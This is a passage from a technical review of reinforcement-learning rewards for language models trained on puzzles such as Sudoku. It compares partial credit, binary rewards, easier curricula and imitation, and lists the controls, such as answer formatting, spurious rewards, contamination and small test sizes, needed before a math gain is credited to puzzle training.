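Suppose the model first guesses a 2 for the third cell of the top row. No digit in that row, column or box rules it out. The guess forces a 1 beside it, a 2 at the end of the third row and a 1 in the third cell of the bottom row. The blank in the second row must be a 2 regardless of the guess. The board now has 14 of its 16 cells filled and no digit repeated in any row, column or box, but it cannot be completed. The third row is missing a 1, but the first column, where its blank is, already has one. The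 bottom row is missing a 2, but the second column, where its blank is, already has one. If the model writes those digits in anyway, it produces the answer shown.

One bad guess has made six of the seven blanks wrong. The share of blanks filled correctly is 1/7 ≈ 0.14, and the completeness reward is (11/23)³ ≈ 0.11. But only two columns break a rule, so the share of rows, columns and boxes that follow the rules is 10/12 ≈ 0.83. The answer with two swapped digits scored 0.75 on blanks and 0.67 on rules, so the two measures rank the two answers in opposite orders.

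Neither measure describes this attempt well. The model made one unsupported guess, drew the right consequences from it and then ignored a contradiction. If it had gone back and changed the guess, the same kind of reasoning would have solved the puzzle, so a score of 0.14 gives too little credit for most of its work. But 0.83 is too high for a board that needs more than a small repair, since most of what the model wrote has to be erased. A score based on filled cells and broken rules would have been even more misleading just before the end, when 14 cells were filled and no rule was broken. On a 9×9 board, the bad guess may come dozens of cells before the contradiction.

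Giving credit for each matching cell can also reward luck. A model that fills the first puzzle's eight blanks with random digits gets two right on average, and at least four right about one time in nine. GRPO then reinforces the luckier guesses. Random guesses almost never earn a binary reward on that puzzle.

### Credit for checked reasoning steps

One way to find out where an attempt improved is to score it at several points. Kunde and colleagues can do this cheaply because a diffusion model can fill in all the remaining text at once at any stage. They score that quick draft with the usual reward and compare it with the score of the finished answer. For a chosen stage of the writing, the credit before they subtract the group's average is

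$$r_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{draft}})$$

The LLaDA model was trained on Sudoku with λ set to 1. If the finished grid has six of eight blanks right and an early draft had three, that stage gets 0.75 for the finished grid plus 0.375 for the improvement, or 1.125 in total. A later stage whose draft already had six right gets only 0.75. With a binary reward, most drafts would score 0, so comparing them with the finished grid would show much less about each stage's progress.

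Rewarding only one step of a solution can sharply reduce accuracy. Alam and Rastogi's other task was to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and the usual method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. When they rewarded only the sorting, the model gave the sorted list as its answer and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward for the final answer and adds separate credit for each part of the reasoning. The model reads premises, rather than a grid puzzle, and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It must write a section arguing for each of the three possibilities and end each section with a verdict on whether that section's conclusion holds. The sections for "true" and "false" can also include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

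The reward for each section has up to three parts:

$$r_{\text{section}} = \lambda_p\, r_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_v\, r_{\text{proof}} + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{consistent}}$$

Each part is 1 or 0. The verdict must be right, Lean must accept the proof, and the verdict must agree with both the proof result and the final answer. The "unknown" section has no proof, so it gets no proof reward. Suppose the statement is true and the model answers "true", but Lean rejects its proof. If the other two verdicts are right and those sections offer no proof, the scores are:

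| Section | Verdict | Proof | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 | – | 1 |

Chen and colleagues compare each section with the same section in the other rollouts, and add the resulting advantage only to the tokens in that section. The whole response still gets the usual advantage for its answer and format.

They tested where the credit should go by training Qwen3-8B with the same rewards applied to different parts of the response. The figures are average accuracy on six sets of logic problems, with 1,700 questions in all:

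| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.7 |
| Section credit added to the matching section | 93.7 |
| Section credit added to the whole response | 90.8 |
| Section credit added to random stretches of text | 86.9 |
| Credit for "true" and "false" swapped | 72.8 |

Putting credit in the wrong place clearly does harm, but the benefit of putting it in the right place is less certain, since it gains only one percentage point over ordinary GRPO, or roughly 16 questions. Random rewards produced most of ordinary GRPO's gain over the untrained model, so small differences in this table are weak evidence that the content of the reward mattered. The full system reaches 96.5%, but it also lets the model use Lean's error messages to repair a rejected proof up to three times during the test.

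Lean checks only the formal proofs, not each sentence of the reasoning around them. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is unprovable, because the model may have failed to find a valid proof. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat two failed proofs as evidence for "unknown", and they judge that verdict against the stored answer.

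## Does partial credit help or harm training?

Partial credit gives a model a training signal even when it never fully solves a puzzle. It can also reward wrong answers so highly that the model keeps producing them instead of learning to solve the puzzle. Experiments have found both effects. Which one occurs seems to depend mainly on how often the model already succeeds and on whether a higher partial score brings it closer to a full solution.

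### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model attempts a Sudoku four times and fills 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the blanks correctly. All four boards are wrong, so with a binary reward every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the share of blanks filled correctly, the best attempt gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the other two get 0, so training can favour the better attempts. We can't tell from this example whether a model that learns to fill 75% of the blanks correctly will go on to fill all of them.

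Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles that their model had never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the text version, the model writes a small program in an invented language, and the checker runs it on a set of test tapes. In the main family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. This is a programming task, not a constraint-satisfaction puzzle, but partial credit works similarly because a program can pass some tests and fail others.

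Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all of its 128 attempts at the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other puzzles from the same family with three different rewards:

- With a binary reward, the model made no progress.
- With the share of tests passed as the reward, the partial score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
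- With the share of tests first and the binary reward afterwards, the rate of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

The number of attempts per step helps explain the third result. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of one in 1,000, about half of the steps would include at least one success, and a lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87. The partial-credit phase therefore only had to raise the success rate from practically zero to a level at which the binary reward had some successes to reinforce.

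This recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. It is also hard to know when to stop a run, because one that is about to succeed can look much like one that never will. Waiting through the 450 flat steps took more than a day on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors.

A short partial-credit phase may also help a model that rarely succeeds. Sun and colleagues report that, for such models, 100 steps with partial credit made later training with the binary reward faster and steadier, but they don't quantify the benefit.

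### How a near miss can hold a model back

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewarding mediocre answers can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, even if the reward ranks every answer correctly. This may explain why training on the share of tests passed stalled.

Their theorem concerns a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes each logit at the rate

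$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the model's average reward. The argument has four steps:

1. A logit rises fast if its output is both common and better than average.
2. If near misses are common and full solutions are rare, the near miss's logit rises faster, although the solution earns more.
3. Probabilities must add up to one, so the growth of the near miss pushes the solution's probability down.
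4. Once the near miss has almost all the probability, the average reward is almost equal to the near miss's own reward. Its advantage is then close to zero, and the solution is too rare to have much effect, so learning nearly stops.

In one of their simulations, the solution earns 1 and has a probability of 5%, a near miss earns 0.8 and has a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs earn −1 and share the other 45%. The average reward is 0, so the solution's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the near miss's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. If the near miss also earns −1, the average falls to −0.9, the solution's rate rises to 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the near miss's becomes −0.05. The solution is then the only output whose logit rises, and it rises almost twice as fast as before, even though the reward no longer distinguishes the near miss from the bad outputs.

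The delay grows without limit as the solution's starting probability p shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that the time to reach a nearly perfect average reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with credit for the near miss, and no faster than p^(−1) without it. The exponents are close, so leaving constants aside, the first bound is only about three times the second when p is one in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees that long delays exist, but it doesn't show that a typical training run has one.

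Real training differs from this model in a way that matters for puzzles. The theorem treats the outputs as unrelated, so raising one logit doesn't directly raise another, but in a language model, a near miss and a full solution may share most of their reasoning. Shang and colleagues show that a near miss need not block the solution if the two have similar internal features, while opposed features make the delay worse. A Sudoku attempt whose reasoning is sound until a slip in the last two cells probably resembles a full solution, so rewarding it may help. An attempt that reaches the same score through guessing probably doesn't resemble one, but it earns the same reward.

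Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of eight rollouts is perfect and the other seven are equally good near misses, the perfect one gets an advantage of +2.65 no matter how much partial credit the near misses receive. The greater danger under GRPO is that perfect answers become so rare that none appears in the group.

Shang and colleagues also tested GRPO on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B. They took ordinary requests and added two instructions about the form of the response, for example that it must start with a verb. All requests in a dataset had the same two instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

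When the untrained model followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while with the binary reward it learned to follow both. When it followed the two about equally often, both rewards usually worked. Results were similar for two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families.

Suppose, for example, that in a group of eight responses, one follows both instructions, five follow only the easier one and two follow neither. With partial credit, their advantages are +1.88, +0.21 and −1.46 respectively, so training makes the half-right responses more common too. With the binary reward, the fully correct response gets +2.65 and all the others get −0.38.

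For some pairs of instructions with a large initial gap, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit. The binary reward sometimes failed on such pairs, especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. A large initial gap is therefore a warning sign but not a reliable test.

A Sudoku reward that counts correct rows, columns and boxes might run into the same problem. Because a model writes the grid row by row, it may find it easier to put four different digits in each row than in each column, and it could settle on boards with correct rows but columns that repeat digits. This is a guess, because Shang and colleagues did not test puzzles.

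### Partial credit with a bonus for a perfect answer

In UltraLogic, Liu and colleagues compared three rewards by training Qwen3-8B on the easy problems from their difficulty experiment. One reward was binary, and the other two gave partial credit. The graded reward was a score from 0 to 1, based on whichever of four measures suited the task, such as the share of correct items or how close a number was to the correct one. The bipolar reward gave 1 for a perfect answer and the graded score minus 1 for any other, so an answer that scored 0.75 earned −0.25.

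The table gives accuracy in percent after two passes through the data. The untrained and binary columns repeat the scores from the difficulty experiment for comparison. The last row is the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Test | Untrained | Binary | Graded | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
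| HMMT 2025 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| BBH | 88.2 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| BBEH | 29.2 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 32.5 |
| ARC-AGI | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Average change | – | +3.2 | +2.0 | +4.8 |

The bipolar reward did best on all six tests. After one pass through the data, it roughly matched the binary reward's results after two passes. The graded reward did worse than the binary reward overall, mostly because of the two AIME competitions, but it was slightly ahead on HMMT and BBH.

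Liu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call the non-negative reward trap. Suppose every answer in a group is flawed and the scores range from 0.7 to 0.9. The answer that scores 0.9 still gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to produce flawed answers. They argue that negative rewards for imperfect answers correct this.

The arithmetic of GRPO contradicts this explanation. Here are the advantages for two groups of four rollouts:

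| Group | Score | Binary | Graded | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect answer | 1.00 | +1.73 | +1.34 | +1.67 |
| | 0.75 | −0.58 | +0.45 | −0.19 |
| | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| | 0.25 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −0.93 |
| No perfect answer | 0.75 | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| | 0.50 (two answers) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.25 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

In the group with no perfect answer, the graded and bipolar rewards give identical advantages. The bipolar reward lowers every score by 1, which also lowers the group's mean by 1, so the shift cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The bipolar reward therefore can't improve on the graded one when every answer in a group is flawed, although Liu and colleagues use this case to motivate it.

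The bipolar reward does help when a group contains both perfect and imperfect answers. In the first group, the near miss gets +0.45 with the graded reward and −0.19 with the bipolar one. This isn't because the bipolar reward uses negative numbers, since adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. A perfect answer then earns 2 and any other answer earns its plain score, which is the sum of the graded and binary rewards. Maniparambil and colleagues used a similar total for their grid puzzles. In effect, the experiment compared a binary reward, partial credit and the sum of the two, and the sum did best.

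Adding the bonus to the graded reward lets the model learn from partial scores when no answer is perfect, and gives perfect answers a clear lead when there are any. But a near miss can still get a positive advantage when another answer in the group is perfect. In a group of 16 whose wrong answers average 0.5, an answer that scores 0.75 gets a negative advantage only if at least three rollouts are perfect. With the graded reward alone, at least nine must be perfect. The bonus also doesn't remove the problem that Shang and colleagues describe. If the solution in their simulation earned 2 instead of 1, the near miss's logit would still rise almost four times as fast as the solution's.

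These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues report only one run for each reward. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 4.8-point gap between the binary and graded rewards is about one and a half problems. Training the same model again with a different random seed can change a score by several points. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of five points, as in Verma's (2026) experiments, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* calculates that reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 16 runs per method. UltraLogic's scores may vary less, since each is an average over 64 answers per problem, but nobody has measured this.

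The experiment also used only easy problems, many of which the model could already solve, so it provides little evidence about a model that never succeeds.

### When a higher score isn't progress

Alam and Rastogi compared exact and partial rewards on their two tasks, which were choosing non-overlapping activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight rollouts per problem. The exact reward was 1 only if the whole list was right. The partial reward gave credit for the entries before the first mistake, minus a deduction if the list was the wrong length.

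They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. The table gives the percentage of problems on which it was:

| Task and what had to be right | Exact reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Activities: the full list | 72 | 71 |
| Activities: how many | 74 | 75 |
| Subsequence: the full list | 42 | 40 |
| Subsequence: its length | 63 | 70 |

On the activities, the choice of reward made almost no difference. On the subsequences, partial credit produced more correct lengths but slightly fewer correct lists. The deduction for a wrong length may explain this, since the model can avoid it by getting the length right even when the entries are wrong. The difference in correct lists is two percentage points, or only about nine of the 428 test problems, so the two rewards may teach the whole task equally well.

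A related experiment shows that partial credit can do lasting damage. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting step throughout training, accuracy collapsed. They also tried that reward as a warm-up, using it for the first 10, 20 or 30 of 120 updates before switching to a reward for the right number of activities. The model recovered after 10 warm-up updates but struggled after 20 or 30, and the version with 30 never improved even on its training problems.

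The order of rewards resembles the one that worked for Sun and colleagues, but the early reward was for something different. A program that passes more tests is often closer to one that passes them all, but a sorted list of every activity is no closer to a valid schedule, because the model still has to leave out activities that overlap. When Alam and Rastogi combined the sorting reward in equal parts with rewards for the right number and the right list, the model didn't collapse, but it did no better than without the sorting reward.

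A partial score can also hide a decline in fully correct answers. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching and rewarded it by the F1 overlap between its answer and the correct one. The reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Anyone training on puzzles with partial credit should therefore track full solutions separately.

For rewards with several parts, Verma proposes scaling the extra rewards by the correctness of the answer, which stops the model from collecting them on wrong answers. But if the extra rewards depend on a full solution and the model never finds one early in training, every rollout gets zero reward, just as with a binary reward.

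### Getting a first success another way

Training with a binary reward sometimes only needs more time, even when most steps are wasted. Verma describes a model with 32 billion parameters that was learning hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. In about 70% of the training steps, every attempt failed, so the model learned nothing and the compute was wasted. Verma nearly stopped the run because it seemed to have failed. But in the steps with mixed results, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning from those.

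If the model never succeeds, the trainer can start with easier puzzles. Sun and colleagues tried this on Manufactoria without partial credit. They trained the model first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. The intermediate puzzles had to require the right kind of reasoning as well as have the right difficulty. One family involved matching patterns of colours, as the target puzzles do, and led to nearly complete success. The other required the model to treat colours as binary digits and compare numbers, and training on the target family then stalled at a low level.

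Sun and colleagues regard this as an advantage of partial credit, since some hard tasks have no suitable easier version. That is rarely a problem for Sudoku, because the generator can make easier boards with the same rules.

In *From Zero to Sudoku Hero* (2025), a report on its own experiments, the AI chip company Cerebras trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not previously trained to follow instructions, only on 4×4 Sudoku boards. The model's average accuracy on those boards rose from 14% to 97%, and its pass@32 from 63% to 99%. On 9×9 boards, which it had never trained on, average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23%, and pass@4 from 5.9% to 28%.

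On 9×9 boards, the model had an accuracy of 23% per attempt but a pass@4 of only 28%. If all the boards had been equally hard, pass@4 would have been about 65%. The model had therefore learned to solve roughly a quarter of the boards fairly reliably but failed all four attempts at 72% of them. A binary reward provides little training signal on those boards. When Cerebras continued training on 9×9 puzzles, the model improved on the easy and medium ones but not on the hard ones. Cerebras found that the model had come to rely on a single strategy, but a method meant to encourage more varied strategies made the 9×9 results worse.

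Cerebras had more success with the standard Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length and needed no practice on 4×4 boards. Cerebras reports gains of 73% in average accuracy and 34% in pass@4 after 375 steps of training on 9×9 puzzles. It discarded groups in which all the rewards were equal, and removed a difficulty level once the model solved more than 80% of the puzzles at that level. Cerebras didn't compare rewards, so the runs can't show whether partial credit would have helped with the hard boards.

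Cerebras suggests trying imitation next. In Li and colleagues' work on picture Sudokus, imitation taught the model to solve enough 4×4 boards for training with the binary reward to begin, but the model solved only 2.4% of the 9×9 boards. At that rate, all eight rollouts would fail about 82% of the time even if every board were equally hard, so the model still needed practice on smaller boards.

Imitation can teach a method the model would be unlikely to find by itself, such as trying a digit and removing it after a contradiction. A partial score only ranks the attempts the model already makes. However, a model trained by imitation may also copy bad habits from the solutions.

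Once the model has found its first solutions, the trainer can also reuse them. Sun and colleagues stored successful attempts and added as many as three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise in accuracy came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level.

### Which choice suits which model?

| The model's current results | Best-supported choice | Main evidence |
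|---|---|---|
| Often solves the puzzles | Binary reward, perhaps with partial credit added | Liu and colleagues found the sum best, with one run per reward |
| Often comes close but rarely succeeds | Binary reward, with enough rollouts to catch the successes | Shang and colleagues' theorem and instruction tests, with exceptions |
| Never succeeds, but can solve easier puzzles of the same kind | Easier puzzles first, then a binary reward | Sun and colleagues on Manufactoria, and Cerebras on Sudoku |
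| Never succeeds, and has no suitable easier puzzles | A short phase of partial credit, then a binary reward | Sun and colleagues, who also found a family where it failed |
| Lacks a method that the puzzles require | Imitation of worked solutions, then a binary reward | Li and colleagues used it to start training but didn't test training without it |

None of these studies compared partial credit, easier puzzles and imitation on the same Sudokus with the same amount of computing. For a puzzle with adjustable difficulty, easier versions are a sensible first choice because they keep full correctness as the goal throughout. Partial credit used alone for the whole of training has the weakest record. Training with it stalled on Manufactoria, models learned only the easier instruction in some of Shang and colleagues' tests, and average gains in UltraLogic were smaller than with the binary reward.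 Alam and Rastogi found partial credit about as good as an exact reward, but no better at teaching models the full answer.

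## What must an experiment rule out before a gain is credited to puzzles?

Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test, trains on Sudoku and then scores 50%. The model may have learned something useful for mathematics from Sudoku, but the rise could also come from mathematics in the training data, a change in how the model writes its answers, a base model that would have improved with almost any training, imitation of a stronger model, or luck on a short test.

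### Mathematics in the training data

ByteDance Seed, MiniMax and *Enigmata* all trained models on puzzles and mathematics together. If such a model gets better at mathematics, the obvious cause is the mathematics training. Maniparambil and colleagues raise this objection to *Enigmata*, which used mathematics problems in both its imitation and RLVR stages, so they trained their own model only on puzzles.

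A run that mixes puzzles with mathematics is still informative if the trainer also does a run with the same mathematics and no puzzles. Comparing the two tests whether puzzles add anything to mathematics training, which is what most developers want to know. Training on puzzles alone tests whether they help by themselves.

Puzzle-only data can still include math practice. Countdown and cryptarithms are arithmetic exercises, so a better arithmetic score after training on them hardly counts as transfer. Sudoku doesn't raise this problem because it uses digits only as labels.

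The base model will also have learned mathematics before the experiment, but this doesn't spoil a before-and-after comparison.

### A new answer format or longer answers

Scoring programs for mathematics often look for the answer inside a "boxed" marker. A model that learns to put its answers there scores higher even if the answers are correct no more often than before.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models that others had trained mostly on mathematics. On one science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. Across 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points when the same responses were scored with a program that also read answers in the text.

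Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the same program read both models' answers. Answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the apparent gain, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. That share was close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair whose base model already boxed its answers when asked.

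The effect was also close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, because both models boxed nearly all their answers. Formatting therefore doesn't necessarily account for 82% of every gain in mathematics after puzzle training. It could even make a gain look smaller than it is, if puzzle training taught a model to put its answers between markers that the mathematics test doesn't recognize.

The remedy takes little effort, since anyone with the stored responses can score them again with a second program. A fair comparison also requires a good prompt for the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, a method that requires no training.

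Length is harder to rule out, because longer working may be how a model solves more problems. Both models should have the same token limit, high enough that neither is cut off often. Longer chains of calculation didn't fully explain the results of Maniparambil and colleagues, because the variant that did best at mathematics wrote shorter unbroken runs of computing and checking than the variant trained with ordinary rewards.

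### A model that improves with almost any reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
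| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. But on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model's training data, the useless and weak rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the useless rewards or got worse.

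Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping amplifies behaviors the model already has. If clipping lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth of its current value in one step, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, while one at 85% could reach 100% without hitting the limit. Random updates could therefore further raise the probability of tokens that were already likely.

One such habit was writing Python code in the reasoning without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. If those rates had stayed the same, using code for every problem would have raised accuracy by 11.5 points. The habit therefore explains at most about half of the random-reward gain, unless the code itself also improved.

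Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From only this part, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, from the family that *SynLogic* used for its puzzle training, completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

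Memorized problems raise the score before training as well as after, so they don't create a gain by themselves, but they do if training makes the model better at retrieving them. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, the correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, so it differed from the random one in more than accuracy.

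Later experiments show that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes hurt performance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that useless rewards helped a Llama model on two sets of reasoning tasks, although the model almost never reasoned in code.

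Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested two versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. One was from the end of general training on text, and the other had further training on 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier version gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which version had generated the responses, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7. In the best single run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

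In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the score on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can evidently improve at mathematics by training on prompts that contain no mathematics problem, if it is ready to improve and the prompt elicits the right behaviour.

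A Sudoku prompt asks the model to reason and give a final answer, which may be enough to bring out mathematical skills the model already has. The direct test is to train the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards. Only a gain beyond what that run produces is evidence that rewarding correct solutions mattered. Each reward scheme needs several runs, because the best random-reward run can show a very large gain. The test should also include mathematics problems newer than the models' training data and a second model family.

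### A teacher that already knew mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues first trained their puzzle-only model to imitate solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, keeping only those that passed the puzzle checker. The examples contained no mathematics problems, but DeepSeek Reasoner had been trained on mathematics, and its patterns of planning and checking were in every solution. The puzzle-only model may have learned those patterns from DeepSeek Reasoner without needing puzzles.

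Training a model to imitate another can be very effective. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The imitation-trained version solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, while a version trained with RLVR lost its advantage over the base model when both had many attempts. The imitation examples weren't limited to puzzles, so the comparison shows how effective imitation is in general.

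Maniparambil and colleagues tested their model before and after each stage, which separates the effect of imitation from that of RLVR. But this doesn't show whether a gain came from the puzzles or the teacher, because the RLVR stage builds on what the model learned by imitating the teacher. A stricter control would have the model imitate the same teacher's solutions to tasks that are neither puzzles nor mathematics. Another option is to avoid a teacher and start with easy puzzles, as Cerebras did with 4×4 Sudokus.

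### Too few questions

AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. The table shows the same calculation for longer tests.

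| Test | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| AMC | 83 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| OlymMATH-Hard | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. But suppose that after puzzle training a model solves five AIME problems it used to miss and misses two it used to solve, raising its score by 10 points. If training had done nothing and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur 45% of the time.

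Many studies average 64 answers to each question. This reduces the error from chance differences between answers to about 1.1 points at most, but with only 30 questions, the set may still happen to suit one model. Averaging also doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which Verma found can be several points. A study therefore needs more questions and more training runs.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

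Even a real gain can mean either that the model solves problems more reliably or that it can solve more of them. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k at a large k measures reach, the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

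Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, RLVR-trained models did better than their base models with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They conclude that RLVR made models more reliable at what they could already do and added no new reasoning.

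Lucky guesses could account for some of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had sound reasoning in at least one response for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on a school mathematics test, and for five of six on AIME. Luck therefore wasn't the main reason the base models solved a wider range of problems.

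Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, see the same pattern but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO:

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
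| 32 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The fall on AIME at 256 attempts is only two problems. On MATH-500 it is 16.

For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated p is 1/8, which puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and make it fail other problems. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model solves some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems. Some of the new successes may be luck, since a model with a true success rate of one in 500 on a problem fails it 256 times in a row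 about 60% of the time. But when the team trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Other work from 2026 is divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving simple steps that the model then combines.

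The two views are closer than they seem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the solution about six times in a million. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model now finds a solution it would not have found before in any practical number of attempts. This may explain the sudden success of Sun and colleagues' model on Manufactoria. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

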